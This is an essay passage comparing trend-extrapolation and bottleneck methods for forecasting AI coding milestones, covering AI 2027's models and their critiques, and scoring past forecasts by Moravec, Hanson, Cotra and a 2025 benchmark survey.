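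Lifland gave the gaps method significantly more weight because he thought it better to model the gaps explicitly than to raise the required horizon to allow for them. In his case, the two approaches give similar results. Raising the required horizon from six months to ten years adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at 4.5 months each. His estimates for the gaps, excluding cost and speed, add up to 17.6 months. Listing the gaps therefore did little to change his estimate of the extra time needed, but it let other people see which parts they disagreed with.

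Lifland's estimate for saturating RE-Bench centred on roughly the end of 2026. Adding 42.5 months gives mid-2030, yet his published median was December 2028. As in the horizon method, most of the difference comes from AI speeding up research. He assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI. AI tools sped up this progress only slightly in 2025, and the model interpolated between the two rates.

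The code did this incorrectly. If AI makes algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast now and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the forecasters wanted the extra speed above 1 to grow exponentially:

$$1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{1/2} \approx 1.87$$

at the halfway point. The program left out the subtraction and applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, which gave $1.1 \times (8.5/1.1)^{1/2} \approx 3.06$. The forecast treats algorithms as half of all progress and computing power as the other half, so overall progress ran at about twice the normal pace at that point instead of 1.4 times. On these figures, 42.5 months of ordinary progress would take 22 months with the faulty formula and 28 with the intended one. Lifland and Jurkovic report that in the full simulation the error moved the median about nine months too early.

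The May 2025 revision had already changed how the model handled research speed. In the April version, doubling research effort permanently doubled the rate of progress, although ideas get harder to find as a field advances. In the new version, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings the same amount of progress. This change alone moved the horizon method's median 13 months later and the gaps method's 8 months later. With all the revision's changes included, the medians moved 18 and 15 months later, respectively.

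Both methods share this part of the model, so they are much less independent than they look. If AI speeds up research less than Lifland expected, both dates should be later, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. Part of it concerned the accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had tried starting the horizon method from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which requires about 36 extra doublings. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

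Lifland replied that nobody should keep the same probability of acceleration after changing the starting point so drastically. He thought the case for acceleration was stronger for long tasks, because going from 100 years to 1,000 probably requires fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, because there are plenty of tutorials for a one-week job, whereas a one-year job requires experience that few people have written down. The May revision moved partly towards Lifland's position by making acceleration more likely at longer horizons, but titotal thought the new version had just as little evidence behind it.

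The objection weakens the horizon method most. Lifland's gaps forecast hardly depends on acceleration, which shortens the time-horizon gap only from 15 months to about 12 because just five doublings are left after RE-Bench.

titotal had other complaints about the gaps method. The logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench never entered the simulation. The forecasters wrote in their own dates for saturation, and although the fit had informed those dates, they differed from it considerably. The ceiling of 2.0 was also a guess. If it had been 1.4, the curve would never have reached the required 1.5. The forecasters answered that a curve with a free ceiling levelled off at 0.5, which could not be right because the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0. They are right about the free fit, but this only establishes that the ceiling is at least 1.0, which leaves room for the values that would change the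 answer.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%. This looks like a symptom of the coding error. Under the intended formula, the multiplier approaches 1 in the past and can't fall below it, while the faulty formula lets it keep shrinking. Checking the model against known history had therefore turned up a real fault, even before the forecasters identified its cause.

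To show how weakly the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's results, with a plausible excuse for ignoring certain points. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never. In titotal's view, adding parameters makes the forecast look more rigorous without making it more reliable.

The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty and accepted several of the criticisms. They withdrew one argument for acceleration, agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical path, and said it was plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model. They had built the RE-Bench part before METR published its time horizons, and afterwards that part mostly delayed the start of the same extrapolation. But in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* they reject most of the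 criticisms and deny that the mistakes make the model bad.

They also defended intuitive estimates as unavoidable, because leaving out an unmeasured factor amounts to assuming that it has no effect. They called their forecast the least bad one available and invited critics to produce a better one. titotal declined to offer another date and recommended plans that work under a wide range of outcomes. That is sensible advice for anyone who can follow it, but a company deciding whether to build a safeguard this year or in five years still has to judge how likely the early dates are. The forecast was useful for that mainly because readers could see its assumptions. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

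### Amdahl's law

Steve Newman raised a different problem in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*. Amdahl's law comes from computing and says that the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole can go. If a share $f$ of the work stays at its old pace and the rest becomes $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, $S$ can't exceed $1/f$. AI research includes much besides coding, such as collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of Newman's post, gives an example with 200 activities in which AI becomes superhuman at 190 but barely helps with the other ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

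Newman was thinking mainly of what follows the superhuman coder. AI 2027 estimated that people would need well over a century to get from there to superintelligence without AI's help, and expected AI to shorten this to a few years, with speed-ups that eventually reached 2,000-fold. But the law also matters for earlier dates. If a superhuman coder only saves time, an 8.5-fold speed-up in algorithmic research requires that no more than 12% of the work stays at its old pace. Coding is just one part of that research, and experiments still take time to run.

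The forecasters answered that an AI system could choose better experiments as well as run them faster, so progress could more than double even if running experiments stayed slow and took half of researchers' time. This is a fair reply for an AI that chooses experiments very well. It is weaker for a superhuman coder, which by definition doesn't have to be able to choose experiments, although Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to be at least as good at choosing them as the typical researcher.

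Commenters also pointed out that Newman had misread the milestones. To count as a superhuman AI researcher, for example, a system must match the best people at every research activity, so by definition no activity remains that only people can do well. If the systems also run 30 times as fast as people, even the ten stubborn activities go 30 times faster, which raises the limit in the example from 100-fold to 3,000-fold.

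In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but noted that such demanding milestones might take longer to reach. A superhuman coder has to handle the hardest part of every engineer's job, and people must build the first one without its help. The concern now applies to the time needed to close the gaps rather than to the speed-ups. In the gap table, the "anything else" entry covers unforeseen gaps, for which Lifland allowed 5.5 months and FutureSearch 14.7. Since closing known gaps often reveals new ones, FutureSearch's figure looks safer.

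Newman also thought the forecasters had underestimated delays, as people usually do when planning complex projects. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, called this a reasonable criticism. Lifland replied that adding time for delays would have made his past forecasts worse, because over three years his estimate for AGI had moved from around 2060 to around 2031. Newman accepted this as evidence but still thought that benchmarks overstated how close AI was to doing real work.

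### The model that replaced the list

In December 2025 the group released a new model, the AI Futures Model, after comparing several ways to forecast. Extending AI companies' revenue until it matched the world economy gave a date around the end of 2031, but the group thought revenue trends changed too often to rely on. They thought estimates based on the human brain's computing power had a good record, but that benchmark scores now gave more direct evidence. They classed arguments about whether AI lacks something essential, such as continual learning, as intuition. They considered all of these relevant to their final judgement, but built the model itself on METR's time horizons.

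The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. This is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder because it doesn't have to be as fast or cheap. The model predicts progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It then uses this to derive the time horizon, and the automated coder arrives when the horizon is long enough.

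The explicit gaps disappeared, so a forecaster who thinks real work is much harder than METR's tasks now has to require a longer horizon, as in the old horizon method. The forecasters used horizons as far apart as 3 and 125 years. Kokotajlo thought 125 years far too demanding, but he admitted that he didn't know whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year one would be needed. Lifland had preferred the gaps method to avoid this kind of number.

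There were probably two reasons for the change. The new model was mostly an attempt to fix the shared part of the old one, AI's effect on research speed, and a list of gaps doesn't help with that. Kokotajlo was also unimpressed by lists of what AI lacks, since developers had overcome so many supposed limits in the past decade. He made partial exceptions for continual learning and data efficiency, where he thought AI might still be far behind people. But he wasn't sure that automating AI research required either, so he weighed them by hand instead of assigning each a number of months.

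With Lifland's central settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the comparable run of the old horizon method. About two of the five years came from a weaker effect of AI on research before full automation. Slower growth in computing power and staff added one year, and changed parameter values added another. The last year came from treating computing power for experiments as a separate input, so that fast coders still have to wait for experiments. This is much like Newman's objection. The group said that the improvements to the model had changed its views more than the new evidence had.

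For the automated coder, the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025 and was glad of it, because by that December he thought his overall median of 2030 was more accurate than the gaps method's median of December 2028.

### Coding uplift and revenue

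The forecasts soon moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was METR's switch to its new task suite, on which recent models had longer horizons.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon. The horizon had become a weak basis for forecasts because nobody knew what value an automated coder needed, or whether any finite value would be enough. The project's preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. It then calculates the date from the number of doublings remaining, as with a time horizon.

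Kokotajlo estimated the uplift in August 2026 at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

The weak point is the present value of the uplift. A study by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average of 4. With the other settings unchanged, a true value of 1.2 in August would move the date to May 2029, and a value of 4 would move it to September 2027. The doubling time depends on similar surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an increase from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. The forecasters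 used a substantially longer one. They reasoned that staff who always exaggerate by a similar amount would distort the level more than the trend. But staff who became more enthusiastic over those seven months would distort both.

Coding uplift accounts for gaps differently from the list. It measures AI's effect on real engineering, so vague instructions, huge codebases and the lack of tests already lower it. It also reflects Amdahl's law. At an uplift of 2, the work takes half as long as it would without AI, and at 20 it takes 5% as long. Extending the trend from 2 to 20 therefore assumes that AI will remove nine-tenths of the remaining time. If AI couldn't speed up a task that took a tenth of the original time, the uplift could never exceed 10, and this limit would be hard to see in the early part of the curve.

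The full model has a setting that describes how the difficulty of coding tasks varies, including whether a few remain out of reach long after AI can do most of the others. This in effect reintroduces the gaps as a statistical distribution, without identifying each one. Forecasters therefore don't have to guess how many months AI will take to learn to handle vague instructions. But if they find out that AI has suddenly become good at this, they can no longer look up how much that should change the date.

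Revenue is the other new measure. The group assumes that the leading developer's annual revenue grows exponentially with capability. So far, it has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. Each forecaster guesses how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder. Unlike uplift, revenue is easy to measure, but it is less closely related to coding ability because it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

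Each forecaster weights the three measures, and uplift gets the most weight. The resulting forecasts were slightly earlier than before. They now assume that developers go as fast as technically possible, so a pause for safety reasons would not count as a failed prediction. Kokotajlo was struck that the three measures gave him almost the same date, and he was also reassured by how the predictions in AI 2027 had fared. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the settings for all three and the group accepts that its existing views may have influenced such choices. The forecasters did mostly avoid looking at the results before choosing.

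Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, still named a particular bottleneck. AI systems' technical skills might improve faster than their honesty and judgement, in which case engineers would have to keep checking their work. The uplift trend already includes the time this checking has taken so far, but the trend would slow if checking became the main obstacle. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He lowered this to 60% to allow for everything the model left out, including this bottleneck, but didn't say how much of the reduction was due to it.

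## How trend forecasts and bottleneck forecasts have scored

Most forecasts of human-level AI are for dates still in the future, so we can't score them yet. Some are old enough that we can check their inputs, such as how quickly computing would get cheaper. Forecasters have also answered many short-term questions whose answers are now known, and the reasons they gave help explain why they were right or wrong.

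### Moravec and the brain's computing power

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would be as powerful as the human brain by about 2020 or 2030. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains his method. A computer needed about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. He then extended the trend in the falling cost of computing to estimate when a $10,000 computer would reach that speed.

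Moravec's hardware forecast did well. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls his forecast for personal computers "remarkably accurate".

In his 1988 book, Moravec forecast humanlike performance in forty years, or about 2028, according to Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*. He later moved the date to around 2040. Neither date has arrived. His forecast for the supercomputer seems to be the source of the 2010 date that people sometimes give for his prediction of human-level AI.

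Still, computers that match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power have existed for over twenty years without producing a human-level mind. His estimate was for running such a mind, which takes much less computing power than training one. Erdil estimates that training takes $10^{24}$ operations, which would have taken the Virginia Tech machine about 3,000 years.

Moravec's success also depended on his choice to extend the price of computing, which was falling steadily, rather than the power of the computers that AI researchers used. Extending that power would have produced a flat line, because it stayed at about a million operations a second for some 35 years, until around 1990, as researchers kept moving to smaller and cheaper machines.

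Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, had a rival forecast based on a bottleneck. He thought existing computers were powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. He was wrong about the computers, since today's systems need far more computing power than any machine of the 1970s had. But they also needed new ideas, such as the transformer, that Moravec's price chart could not have predicted.

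### Hanson's century

In 2012, Robin Hanson made a forecast by extending a trend based only on expert opinion. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his own area of AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, and a few colleagues roughly agreed. At that pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. He concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away.

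He kept adding answers from other experts until 2017, and some are specific enough to check. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years, which implies another 80 years. In 2016 Henry Kautz estimated 10% for language, which implies another 180 years, although he had noticed progress speeding up. By 2025, GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. That test doesn't cover everything a linguist would include, but the 80-year forecast was clearly too long.

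AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's calculation to a larger survey from 2016. The answers from Hanson's experts implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020 for human-level AI, while the 2016 responses implied 36 years. Much of the difference seems to come from how long people had worked in their fields.

| Time in the field (2016 survey) | Responses | Implied wait from 2020 |
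|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

Accelerating progress would produce this pattern. Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance to human ability, and the total covered doubles every five years. Someone who joined twenty years ago has seen the field cover about 9% of the distance and, extending that average pace, would predict another 192 years. Someone who joined five years ago would predict 90 years. If the doublings continue, the field will reach human ability in about 17 years. The veterans have more data, but averaging over their whole careers hides the recent pace.

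Hanson's forecast is poor evidence against extending trends in general, because it used a straight line and a unit, "fraction of the distance", that nobody can measure. It does show that a forecaster can take the outside view and still make a bad forecast.

### The input that failed in biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report combined trends in computing with several guesses about how much computation it would take to train a human-level system. Most of the guesses were based on biology, such as the size of the brain or the computation done by evolution. Her median date was about 2050. Scott Alexander reviews her inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using data that Epoch AI has collected since.

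Cotra was close on the growth of spending and the price of computation. She left out the growing length of training runs, which made her forecast for computing power somewhat too low. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate is about 200%. Because of both errors, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

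The 30% came mainly from one paper on image recognition. In 2019 the best model could match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computation. The computation required had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra made this estimate more pessimistic because she reasoned that researchers improve fastest on narrow tests they can target directly, and that a transformative system might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

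To estimate how much each error mattered, the table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by a factor of $10^{12}$ at a constant growth rate. That is roughly the increase Alexander has in mind.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow $10^{12}$-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Algorithms improve 68% a year | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
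| Algorithms improve 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Computing power also corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

This leaves out most of her model, so the waits are not her forecasts. But they suggest that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have removed most of the error. Her pessimistic adjustment accounts for about four years of the error, and the slow trend in image recognition for another five.

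Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks, because researchers have already found most of the easy improvements on simple tasks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that most estimates of algorithmic progress in the main training stage of language models are several-fold a year. Cotra had extended a real trend, but it came from an easier problem than the one she wanted to forecast. She had warned that algorithmic progress was the input she had researched least.

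Tom Davidson's 2023 model built on Cotra's and originally put full economic automation at around 2040. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, newer data move that date to 2030. Alexander thinks Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for AGI mattered little, because the highest and lowest guesses cancel out and the most plausible one lies near the average. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this estimate was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

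Nobody can yet say how accurate her AGI date is, because AGI has not arrived, so both sides are judging it partly by what forecasters now believe. Her estimates of yearly growth can now be compared with data.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that it recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. The group was not typical, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The table gives the benchmark results, starting from the scores as they stood after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

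| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The forecasters anticipated most of the year's very rapid progress, although their forecasts were much too low for Cybench and OSWorld and too high for SWE-bench.

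A few dozen people explained their answers, which gives some rare evidence about forecasting methods. On Cybench, low forecasts often came from people who cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny. On RE-Bench, people who relied more on past rates of improvement mostly forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result was within that range. Some of the others forecast above 1.82, the highest average the tasks allow.

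Several people argued that SWE-bench scores were on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach the maximum. Faulty tests may have prevented this. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved all of the benchmark's other problems would score about 84%, which is below the median forecast.

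Forecasts of revenue were much too low. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from the correct $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many assumed would have produced only $13–19 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Extrapolation failed here by predicting too little growth, whereas sceptics usually warn that it predicts too much.

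People also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. They put it at 30%, partly because they doubted that a model could help non-experts much, but OpenAI raised the rating. This is only moderate evidence that they were wrong about the models, since a developer may raise a rating as a precaution.

The survey also compared people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight lead could easily be chance. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades if they think benchmarks leave out most of what matters. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of AI 2027 and Ege Erdil, and no benchmark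 result for 2025 could have settled it.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in their subjects and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term questions. The two groups were equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025.

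This result might suggest that detailed knowledge of a field adds little to good forecasting habits, but it doesn't directly compare trend forecasts with bottleneck forecasts. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and experts differ in more than how often they use trends, and people in both groups can extend a trend or consider what AI lacks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both predicted too little progress in earlier forecasts on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's newer panel seems to have repeated the mistake. Its median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks, was 14%, and the best systems have reached 33%.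 A quarter of the superforecasters, however, expected at least 60% by 2030.

### AI 2027 after its first year

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress to the end of 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories. The average over the 15 individual predictions is 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, and the group did not want one topic to dominate.

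The individual results vary a lot. In the story, the best SWE-bench score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the story. The speed-up of AI research looks well behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters now think they overestimated it at the start.

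The score for the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The predicted pace was therefore nearly right by the first measure and about 50% too fast by the second. The central trajectory is the fairer test of the model, but most readers in April 2025 saw the original curve.

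Small differences in the grade shift the group's forecast by months. AI 2027 has AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. The group favors a later window, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

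The scenario also predicted that agents which order food or manage a budget would struggle to get widespread use in 2025, and that agents in general would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. The group judges both predictions broadly right, although coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. These predictions about what the systems of 2025 would still lack did better than the scenario's extrapolation of SWE-bench. However, they were vaguer, which made them easier to get right, and the group was grading its own work.

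A 2026 forum post grading Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* essays after two years found similarly mixed results. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The clearly wrong prediction was that open-source models would fall behind, which is little evidence for or against his extrapolation of computing power or his list of obstacles.

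### Claims that AI would or would not do something

Few people who say that language models lack something essential also name a task and a date. Armstrong and Sotala sorted past predictions about AI by type and put arguments about whether an approach can work at all in a separate category. One of their examples is David Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology (the theory of knowledge). Because the claim has no date, a working AI could refute it, but failing to build one could not confirm it, however many years passed.

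The sceptical claims that can be checked have a mixed record. The forum post that expected scores on the ARC benchmarks to stay low for years was wrong. Patel's claim that continual learning was a major bottleneck has held up better, judging by the modest gains on Continual Learning Bench. Given those gains, Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning will be solved in 2026 looks doubtful, though the year is not over.

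Enthusiasts have missed some dates by a wide margin. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, but it did not. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. None did in 2025, though events given a 60% chance should fail to happen about 40% of the time.

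None of the three, as quoted, had fitted a curve, so their misses count against confident optimism rather than trend forecasting. Likewise, someone who says AI will never write a good poem may have no idea which ability it would need, so being wrong wouldn't discredit people who study bottlenecks carefully.

Famous predictions are a poor sample for judging accuracy, because people repeat the ones that make a good story. Suppose sceptics make 100 claims about what AI won't do within five years, and half turn out to be right. If writers retell 90% of the wrong claims but only 10% of the right ones, readers will hear 45 failures and 5 successes, and the sceptics will seem to be wrong 90% of the time. Sceptical writers can make enthusiasts look less accurate in the same way. Alexander's failed plateaus, Erdil's short-sighted economists, and lists of people who promised AGI by last year are all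 collections of this kind.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scores a fixed list of milestones from a survey of AI experts, such as winning the World Series of Poker. The experts expected six of them too early and six too late, usually by only a little. That is a good result, but twelve milestones are too few to rule out a substantial bias. Even if experts expected 70% of all milestones too late, a set of twelve would still split evenly about 8% of the time.

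### Long-range forecasting in other fields

Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert forecasts for decades. Tetlock concluded in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and a few lucky hits. In his earlier research, expert accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years ahead. If AI is similar, a predicted date of 2040 deserves little confidence, whether it came from extending a trend or listing bottlenecks.

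Some quantities are easier to forecast. In a 2023 study of slowly changing political conditions, experts forecasting 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts' score is impressive only if the events were fairly common, because if only 8% of them happened, somebody who answered 8% every time would also score about 0.07.

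Scoring rules also give little reward to forecasters who take rare breakthroughs seriously. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. In most years, a forecaster who says 0% scores better than one who says 2%. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the 2% forecaster comes out only slightly ahead, with a total penalty of 0.98 against 1.00. A forecaster who gives a small yearly chance to a breakthrough in continual learning has the same problem. Sempere also worries that people who do well on short-term questions learn to expect little change, which could make them worse at long-term ones.

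The writer Dan Luu compared futurists' predictions with what happened. As Sempere reports, those who applied one big idea to everything did poorly, even when the idea was sound, such as "Moore's law is supremely important". The more accurate futurists understood their subjects deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. This counts equally against extending a curve without knowing what drives it and explaining every failure of AI by one favourite missing ability. But Luu compared people, many of whom probably used several methods, so his findings can't show how accurate trend forecasting is.

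### How well the scores separate the methods

The explanations people gave for their forecasts in the 2025 survey are the closest thing to a direct comparison. Extending past rates worked on RE-Bench, and failing to do so hurt forecasts on Cybench. For revenue, extending past growth gave too low a figure, and reasoning about the S-curve gave one that was too high. These results slightly favour extending trends when forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead. But only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, and many of the explanations were vague. Most of the 33 who gave reasons for their revenue forecast did not make clear which kind of revenue they meant.

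Five benchmarks are also far too few to compare the two methods. If trend forecasts were closer to the result than bottleneck forecasts on 60% of questions, a useful advantage, researchers would need about 200 independent questions to have a good chance of detecting it. Benchmark questions are not independent, because each better model raises scores on most of them at once. A year of unusually fast progress can therefore make every optimistic method look accurate.

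Even a clear result on benchmarks might not carry over to real work. Patel has observed that models become more impressive at the rate optimists expect and more useful at the rate pessimists expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. Revenue is a better measure of usefulness than a test score, but customers may be paying for help with parts of a job when AI still can't do the whole job alone. A trend forecaster and a bottleneck forecaster could both predict next year's SWE-bench score correctly and still disagree by ten years about when AI will be able to do the client's month-long software project.

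A better survey would ask people to record their method before seeing any results. It would also pair each benchmark question with one about real work. For example, it could ask people to predict the score on a coding test and the share of week-long projects that a company's agents finish without help. If bottleneck forecasters are right that benchmarks leave out something important, they should do better on the questions about real work, even if trend forecasters do better on the benchmark questions.
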